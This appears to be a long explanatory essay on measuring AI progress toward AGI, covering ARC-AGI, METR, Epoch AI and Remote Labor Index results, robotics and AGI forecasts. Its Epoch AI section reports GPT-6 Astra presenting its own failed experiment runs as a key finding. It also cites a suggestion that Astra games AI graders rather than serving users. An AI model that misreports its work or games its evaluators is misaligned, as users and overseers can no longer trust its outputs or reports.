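On 2 December, Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page note, written with help from ChatGPT, that explains one part of the argument. According to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), Holtz takes a weighted sum over certain primes and samples it at fourth powers such as 1, 16 and 81. She proves that if the sum stays below a certain limit, the Riemann hypothesis is true, because a zero in the wrong place would make the sum exceed that limit. Anyone with the right training can now follow this step. The hardest part is proving that the sum does stay below the limit, and for that the note relies on the Lean code.

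The mathematicians' complaint is about what people understand, which is a separate issue from whether language models understand anything. A proof can be unreadable because its author understands nothing or is bad at explaining, and we can't tell which from the code. A better test of understanding would be whether Claude can use the same ideas on other problems. Alpöge expects the method to extend to a still more general form of the hypothesis, and on 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension to a wider family of zeta functions. Axiom's proof takes three results from the literature as given, and somebody still has to confirm that the code states them correctly.

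## How well models learn in unfamiliar settings: the ARC-AGI tests

In the ARC-AGI tests, a model has to work out the rules of each task itself, and in the newest version it has to discover the goal too. François Chollet published the first version in 2019 with his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. ARC Prize, a foundation he co-founded, now runs the series.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

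Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. Suppose two people play a card game equally well, but one has played ten rounds and the other ten thousand. The first is the better learner, unless they already knew a very similar game. Skill alone is therefore weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer with enough data can give a machine almost any single skill. Chen and colleagues took the opposite view in their example of the two chess masters.

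The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) applies the same idea to AGI, defining it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. To limit the advantage of prior knowledge, the tests contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols. They require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as knowing that objects persist, that one shape can be inside another and that some things pursue goals. The foundation keeps the puzzles it uses for official scores private.

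### Two generations of grid puzzles

In ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then has to apply it to a new grid. In one published puzzle, the first grid has winding green lines on a black background. The second is the same except that every area completely enclosed by green has turned yellow, while areas with a gap in their outline stay black.

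People need about 30 seconds for such a puzzle, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private set scored 97% and 98%. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles, but ARC Prize scored it on private ones. Chollet said o3 showed an ability to adapt to new tasks "never seen before in the GPT-family models" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

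ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format but combines several rules in one puzzle, and people take about five minutes on each. The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports the result for the model that had just impressed Chollet. At least two people solved each puzzle, but *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimates that the average tester solved no more than about 53%. GPT-5.2 and a system built on Gemini 3 Pro passed that figure, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.5% in July 2026.

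ARC Prize suspects that practice explains part of this rise. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions with a program and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the grids as arrays of numbers without saying which colour each number stood for. The model still wrote about "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the correct colours for those numbers. This is good evidence that Gemini's training data included many ARC puzzles, though not that it included the private ones. Under Chollet's definition, a high score after that much practice shows less intelligence than the same score without it.

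### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing on the screen explains what the keys do or how to win. In the game tu93, for example, the player has to get through a maze by finding out how to move, then what happens on meeting a guard, then how the patrols travel. Nine of 13 human testers completed all the game's levels.

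ARC Prize scores each completed level by the number of actions the player used:

level score = (human baseline ÷ model's actions)²

If the human baseline on a level is 10 actions and the model takes 20, it scores 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. In official runs, however, ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the baseline, so a model that needed 100 actions would score zero. Later levels count for more, and time spent thinking doesn't affect the score. A model that finished every level of every game but took three times as many actions as the baseline would score only 11%, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model solved few games.

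Reports disagree about the human baseline because ARC Prize changed it. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. But in at least one level, an early choice could rule out the shortest route, so a lucky player could set an unfair standard. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced a switch to the median player on each level. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that very good play on one level could make up for slightly poor play on another. Together, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

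The median covers only people who completed the level. ARC Prize uses the third-fastest player if four or five people completed it, and by the same rule would use the slower player if only two did. A model that matches the baseline has therefore matched a typical successful player, and many players weren't successful. ARC Prize calls the games "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least two people finished each one. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, testers finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%).

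At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between moves. In one run with the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

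ARC Prize found that the best models, once they have figured out how a game works, generally play about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games. But Astra was efficient only in the number of actions it took. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

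Other companies caught up within weeks. The table gives a selection from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Listed in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| 17 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
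| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are almost equally good at the grid puzzles, but one scores 72% on the games and the other less than 3%. If the tests all measured a single ability to learn, we would expect their game scores to be closer. Part of the gap may come from the harness, since the table includes scores from different harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol's score comes from the standard harness, while GPT-6 Astra's seems to come from the one that preserves reasoning.

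### Does the score belong to the model?

The dispute over harnesses began in July, when OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol scored so poorly on the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the same games.

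The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet responded by ruling out harnesses that are built for the test or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that a company offers to all its customers, provided that testers report the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize had good evidence for excluding custom harnesses. Researchers at Duke University developed one using a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. The researchers had supplied a strategy that worked for some games, so the higher score partly measured their own intelligence.

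The harness behind Astra's 99.9% is different because it contains no strategy for the games. It uses documented features that any OpenAI customer can turn on, although Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes it as inaccessible to rival developers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with this harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points above its best score with the standard harness. Memory clearly matters a lot, although a model on that setting can still reason in the text it writes with each move.

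But TNW's title is an overstatement, because the same harness raises a weaker model's score much less. A commenter on Hacker News quotes OpenAI's estimate that Sol would have scored about 30% with it. On that estimate, replacing Sol with Astra adds about 70 points with this harness and 55 with the standard one, so most of the improvement since July comes from the model. The most widely shared comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, exaggerated the improvement by using a different harness for each.

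The 99.9% figure is also the fairer comparison with people, since human testers could remember their earlier thinking. ARC Prize still believes an AGI should manage with the standard harness by choosing what to write down. That is a reasonable test of note-taking, but nobody has tested how well people would do if they forgot everything except their notes after each move.

OpenAI added to the confusion by revising its launch figures. A draft sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, and the published version gave a higher one. In ARC Prize's results, Astra scored 98.6% at the maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% one or two settings lower, and OpenAI chose the better run for the published version. The choice made little difference, since Astra's lowest score with that harness was 96.7%.

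### Astra's notes and Marcus's vindication

Astra's notes from the standard harness look more like computer code than English. In the game s5i5, where the player extends, shortens and rotates coloured mechanisms, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" as a plan for the mechanisms of colours 8 and 10. It also listed the coordinates of the control for each operation. In another game it recorded the turn number, the player's position and direction, and what the player was carrying. ARC Prize had seen similar but less precise notes from other models.

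We can't assume that a model's account of its own thinking is accurate, as the example of Claude's addition showed. But Astra probably did rely on its notes, because the standard harness deletes its private reasoning, and the notes were the only place it could keep conclusions that the record of moves didn't show.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" because he has argued for almost a decade that AI needs symbolic world models, which represent objects and rules explicitly, and an OpenAI product was now building them. He considers Astra an advance, but says his verdict is tentative because OpenAI has revealed little about how the system works. He thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

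Astra's success supports Marcus's view that explicit symbols are useful for this kind of problem. It gives less support to his view that engineers have to add a symbolic component to a neural network, because as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, Astra invented its notation in ordinary text. Separate tools do help. In an additional test, ARC Prize let Astra run code, and while playing tu93 it wrote one program to find routes through the maze, others for combat and patrols, and one to compare its predictions with what happened. This is the kind of hybrid Marcus recommends, except that the model wrote the symbolic programs itself.

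Researchers working with small budgets have found stronger support for hybrids of symbolic and neural methods. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that solves 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 contest, the program scored 31.5%, while the winner alone scored 24%. A hand-built symbolic component therefore helps, but it is evidently not necessary, since GPT-6.2 scores 95.8%.

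### Are these still scaled pattern matchers?

The ARC-AGI results support critics of scaling more than critics of language models. ARC Prize reports that models with pre-training alone still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, after years of growth in size and data. Scores rose only when developers trained models to reason before answering. Chollet said in 2024 that language models were a dead end for AGI and that OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years, according to Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. He was right about pre-training alone, at least on his tests, but developers built the successful systems by training language models further.

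Astra is harder to describe as a pattern matcher. It could not have learned from patterns in its training text what a particular shape does in a private game. It had to find out by acting, and it usually needed fewer actions than a person who succeeded. Luck can't explain this, because ARC Prize aimed to reject any level that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, apart from some easy opening levels.

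A critic could reply that Astra matches patterns at a higher level. If OpenAI trained it on thousands of artificial games, it may have learned common mechanisms, such as switches and patrols, and only had to recognise which ones a new game used. In a February post quoted on Hacker News, Chollet expected the test to last about a year but warned that scores would rise fast if large companies targeted it directly. Games that signal when the player has completed a level are also easy to train on, because developers can generate endless examples and check the results automatically. Marcus makes the same point about mathematics in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*.

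Evidence from other tests is mixed. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, ranked Astra above 267 other models. But the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 points on its own index, the same score as Sol. If Astra were a far better learner in general than Sol, we might expect a clearer improvement on that index, though many of its tests depend more on stored knowledge than on learning.

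People also rely heavily on recognising familiar mechanisms when they play a new game. The human testers had lifetimes of experience with doors, mazes and probably other video games. So even if practice explains Astra's score, that doesn't show that Astra fails to learn, but it limits how far we can generalise from the score. ARC Prize deliberately made the private games different from the public ones and from each other, which makes narrow practice less useful. A stronger test would use a kind of task that no developer had thought to generate.

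### Replacing a test that models have passed

Some people thought the 99.9% score settled the argument. The Hacker News commenter who quoted OpenAI's estimate thinks Astra and its harness must be "effectively AGI", because they passed the best-known test of progress toward it. ARC Prize considers Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. ARC Prize is already thinking about a successor test for open-ended innovation.

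To critics, this looks like moving the goalposts, and ARC Prize's earlier publicity gives them some grounds. When it released its data on human players, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." If the gap between people and models was evidence that AGI had not arrived, critics can reasonably ask why closing the gap isn't evidence that it has.

Failure on the test is more conclusive than success. By ARC Prize's definition, a system that can't learn simple games as efficiently as people isn't AGI, but one that can may still be unable to learn a trade. ARC Prize says it made this clear at launch. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Chollet had also said a rapid rise in scores would represent real progress toward AGI.

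Chollet kept to this after the rise. Pixel Magazine reports that he said progress had been twice as fast as he predicted, and that he brought forward his forecast for AGI. That he revised his forecast as well as replacing the test suggests he was not moving the goalposts.

Replacing a solved test also makes practical sense. When the best models all score between 97% and 100% on a test, its scores no longer show which is better, and each new model has had more opportunity to train for it. But a series of tests that can only rule AGI out will never establish that it has arrived unless somebody says when the series should stop. Chollet proposed a stopping point in his December 2024 report on o3, saying that AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

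ARC Prize followed that rule for ARC-AGI-3 by testing every game on members of the public and keeping only the games that at least two people could finish. The rule may be harder to follow for a test of open-ended innovation, since most people never make a scientific discovery or found a new field. If ordinary people could not pass the next test, a model's failure would no longer show that it learns less well than they do.

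## Whether test scores carry over to open-ended and physical work

Formal proofs and video games have fixed rules, and a program can check whether a model has succeeded. Critics now base much of their case on work that lacks these advantages because it is long, hard to check or physical.

### How long a task can a model finish?

METR's time horizon, the measure whose 50% success rate Marcus objects to, rates tasks by how long they take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to complete software tasks as fast as they can, and averages their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which has this general form:

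chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is eight hours and *b* is 1, the agent succeeds half the time on eight-hour tasks, 80% of the time on two-hour tasks and 99% of the time on tasks of about five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short. It expects them to grow at about the same rate as horizons for lower success rates.

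Agents usually finish tasks much faster than people, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon doesn't usually work for eight hours. Its chance of success also varies across eight-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

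Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a time horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with an uncertainty range of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. METR (2026) had described this problem in January. Metavert found no later update in early October, so METR's graph still had no measurement of GPT-6 Astra.

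METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained, and a program scores the results. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours, because an experienced employee who already knew the project would be faster.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate on real research tasks inside the company rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. This puts the 50% horizon for such work at roughly two or three hours, far below METR's 16 hours. Part of the difference is that OpenAI's researchers know their own systems, while METR's contractors are new to the work and so take longer on the same task. Success also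 varied greatly by the kind of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

### Single assignments and whole projects

For GDPval, OpenAI had experienced professionals write tasks based on their own work. The model receives a clear request and the files it needs. Other professionals then compare its finished document with a human's, without knowing which is which, and the score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such tests to correlate with real usefulness, but they don't expect it to show that a model could do a whole job.

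OpenAI now also uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). In a more direct test of reliability reported in the same article, Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, so an employer who needed the right answer every time would still have to check the work.

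Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* tests agents on 240 complete, real freelance projects in 23 fields. Together they represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and nearly $600 per project. Human evaluators compare the agent's result with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

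When the benchmark launched in late 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about 6 of the 240 projects. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. This is rapid progress, although the best agent still failed more than four projects in five.

GPT-5 scored 57% on the Hendrycks definition of AGI but 1.7% on the index. These scores are consistent because a model can have many of the abilities a project needs and still fail because it lacks one. Many of the projects also require video, architectural drawings or 3D models, so a low automation rate may partly reflect difficulty with those file types.

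AA-Briefcase, from Artificial Analysis, has less of that problem because it consists of office work. Models get projects that would take weeks, built from thousands of messages, meeting transcripts and data files. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on 3% of the 91 tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models overlooked whole files, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that emerged only from combining several sources. A busy manager would find those omissions harder to notice.

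### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the results by the standards it applies to employees, using a list of requirements for each task. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%.

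In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with those two newer models and four others. Epoch again graded the work by hand. No model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, no better than its predecessor in October, while Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

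On the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempt and miss the most important findings in their own results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to check itself may not help much. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a cluttered chart, whereas Epoch's designer made a simple one.

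These are failures of judgement rather than knowledge, and the usual benchmarks don't seem to capture them. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, yet they were 17 points apart on Epoch's work. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz suggests this is partly because, he thinks, Astra is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. He also quotes the media company Every, where nobody who tried Astra for their real work switched back to it.

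Epoch's test is small and covers one unusual workplace. Epoch also removes tasks that models have mastered, which makes it less surprising that no model met the standard on any task. It dropped a basic charting task from the October round after Fable 5.1 began to produce acceptable charts on most first attempts, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

A model's average score can also rise for a long time before it completes any task. Suppose a task has 20 requirements, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. At 65% per requirement, it completes the whole task about once in 5,500 attempts. At 82%, it succeeds about 2% of the time, at 95% about 36%, and at 99% about 82%. Real requirements differ in difficulty, and models may fail the same hard ones every time. But the example shows why the share of finished tasks is a poor guide to how fast models are improving,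 and why that share might rise suddenly.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes similar faults in a longer project. Researchers took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave an AI agent six days to investigate each one. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections.

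The two agents had no trouble reading the literature or running hundreds of experiments, but they abandoned their most ambitious ideas within a day, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. When automatic reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats. Both finished with more than half their budget unspent, though their instructions encouraged them to use it. These are only two cases, and the human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Their preferences don't affect the evidence from the unspent budgets.

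### Learning to drive in twenty hours

After Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun replied on 22 November 2026 that this would be "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" (NDTV, 2026). He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, but that despite billions of hours of training data there is still no "level-5" car, which could drive itself anywhere a person could. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without any training.

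Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers, which shows that a machine can acquire much of the skill of driving. They aren't level 5, however, because they operate only in areas their companies have prepared for. One reader argued that self-driving cars also outperform people, but to establish that we would need crash rates for both on similar roads.

The record of self-driving cars supports LeCun's point about how much practice machines need. Transformer reports that Waymo's system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, a teenager's 20 hours of practice cover 600 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven more than 300,000 times as far on roads alone. But Waymo's driving system is not a language model, so its record doesn't show whether language models can learn to drive or how much data they would need.

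Another reader pointed out that "the 17 year old had 17 years of training". At 14 waking hours a day, 17 years is about 87,000 hours, and a billion hours of driving data is still more than 11,000 times as much. Hardly any of the teenager's hours involved driving. The teenager spent them walking, watching traffic and guessing what other people were about to do, and can apply all of this in a car. Critics doubt that machines can transfer learning in this way.

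### Language models with robot bodies

If general training transfers to physical control, a language model should be able to operate a robot without millions of hours of practice. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

Other tests show rapid improvement. On RoboDojo, which uses a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 64.9%. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 beat most systems built specifically to control robots and improved even at tasks it had never explicitly trained for. On Ember-0, another robotics test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41%, compared with a previous best of 20%.

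This is the best available reply to LeCun, because it looks like the transfer that lets a teenager learn to drive quickly. But a failure rate of four in ten is still far worse than an eight-year-old's. A simulation also leaves out much of what makes the physical world difficult, such as worn joints and slippery surfaces. Real robots do well in controlled settings. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That is good enough to be useful, but it covers only one job in one kind of place, and the system still fails about once every 25 attempts.

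### Learning that lasts

Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience after training has ended. People do this all the time, which is why they are usually better at a job after a year than on the first day. Developers normally freeze a language model's weights before releasing it. The model can still learn within a session because its input includes what has happened so far, which is how GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games. But when the session ends, what it learned is lost unless the harness saves it, and the next session starts from the same weights.

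Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether models learn from their mistakes by having them play the complex board game *Earthborne Rangers* repeatedly and checking whether their later games go better. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that there was little evidence of such improvement. Yet Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, the best models went from struggling with the video game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of runs at base difficulty. Both findings can be true because developers keep replacing their models, and a new model may play far better than the one before it even if neither improves with practice.

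Developers can't simply keep updating a model's weights while it is in use, because training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Everyday work also rarely shows clearly which actions deserved a reward. So developers mostly rely on saved notes, and on using what they learn from one model's use to train the next.

Notes work well for facts. An assistant can record that a client dislikes pie charts and follow that note from then on. It is much harder to write down how to tell when a chart is too crowded. People learn that by making charts and watching colleagues react. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style to work from and still missed what mattered in it. Retraining can teach such skills, but it is slow, and a developer is unlikely to do it for the habits of one small office.

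Of the gaps that critics point to, the lack of lasting learning shows the least sign of closing. Success at long computer tasks and at robot control has roughly doubled or better within a year on several measures. Models' judgement on open-ended work seems to be improving more unevenly, since Fable improved and Astra did not. I know of no comparable trend for lasting learning, although the EBR-bench result is older than GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2.

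### Does AGI need physical skill?

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. He thinks Fable 5.2 "almost" meets that standard, but its weak spots are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. He admits his definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one of many tasks.

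That omission may be reasonable, depending on what the definition is for. If AGI means having a mind as capable as a person's, physical skill doesn't belong in it, as the example of Stephen Hawking suggests. If it means being able to take over people's work, as Gubrud's definition and OpenAI's charter suggest, leaving out plumbers, nurses and cooks makes the target much easier to reach. A company can use either definition, but if it announces AGI based on mental ability alone, it can't fairly predict the economic effects of a system that can also do physical work.

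LeCun's example matters under both definitions because it is mainly about how much practice a learner needs. Researchers could test the need for practice separately from strength or dexterity by giving people and models the same unfamiliar remote-controlled machine, with the same camera view and controls, and counting the hours each needs to become competent.

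## What forecasts and bets about AGI have shown

Forecasts and bets about AGI test both criticisms. A prediction can be scored only if its question can eventually be answered, so if AGI is not measurable, forecasts should depend heavily on how the question is worded, and bets should be hard to settle. If language models are not progress toward general intelligence, sceptics' predictions for specific dates should have held up better than their opponents'.

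### One survey, two dates

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

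An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Both questions also concerned what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Yet the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had already found the same kind of gap. Researchers put the date for all tasks at 2061 and the date for full automation of labour at 2138, 122 years after the survey.

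Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. Before answering, people in the occupations group considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job they expected machines to take over late. This may have made them think of harder cases. They may also have thought more about physical work, or about how slowly employers change.

The format of the question mattered too. Some respondents gave the year in which they expected the chance of machines doing every task to reach 50%, and their answers averaged 2040. Others gave the chance for fixed years, and their answers put the 50% point at 2057. The date moves by 17 years when the question changes form, and by 69 when "tasks" becomes "occupations", so we can't treat 2047 as the field's considered estimate.

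The same survey asked about 39 narrower tasks, and those answers are easier to check. Respondents expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years, or about 2050. They expected robots to be able to wire a new house a decade earlier. The Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, was solved in 2026, while robots are still far from being able to wire a house. The respondents' date for mathematics was therefore about 24 years too late, and they had the order of the two tasks wrong.

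### What counts as AGI on Metaculus

People on the forecasting site Metaculus give probabilities for questions with written rules. The site's easier AGI question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, requires a single system to pass a Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam) and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In December 2024, the median forecast was 11 December 2026.

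The question was written before ChatGPT, and its rules require the system to have seen fewer than ten SAT papers in training, which was a sensible guard against memorisation. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen far more than ten, so on a strict reading it could complete every task on the list and still not qualify.

Anthony (2020) posted the harder question on the site, about when the first "general AI system" will be devised. Its rules, as copied in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, require the system to assemble a complicated model car and pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose it as a machine. In 2020 the median forecast was about 50 years away. In October 2025 it was June 2033, with the middle half of the forecast running from October 2028 to June 2045. By March 2026 the median had moved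 to September 2032, according to Longterm Wiki.

A machine that met all these rules might still be unable to hold a job, and a highly capable one might fail them because it couldn't build the car. Traders in a small play-money market, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put the chance at 76% that whatever met the rules would not deserve to be called AGI. The market's creator would judge this by whether the name felt right. Another market, Manifold's *When will there be an AGI for most tasks I care about?*, resolved yes for 2025 because one person got an AI to do more than five tasks on a personal list.

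The essay *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* argues that a bad measure is worse than none. For example, defining happiness as the number of times someone smiles in a day would make us understand it less well. The essay says in advance that no benchmark score, even 100%, could show that a system is AGI. But it also cites the GPT models' nearly flat scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as evidence of slow progress on tasks that are hard for models. GPT-5.6 Sol has since scored 92.5% on these puzzles. A sceptic can consistently deny that this makes Sol an AGI, but anyone who took the flat scores as evidence of slow progress should also take the rise as evidence that progress has been fast.

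### Experts who changed their minds

The best-known survey on the second criticism comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society. In March 2025, its panel on the future of AI research reported that 76% of 475 respondents, most of them academics, thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

This is good evidence that the second criticism was a mainstream view among researchers in early 2025. It is harder to say whether later events count against that view, because much of the progress since then came from reinforcement learning, and respondents might disagree about whether that is a current approach or a new one.

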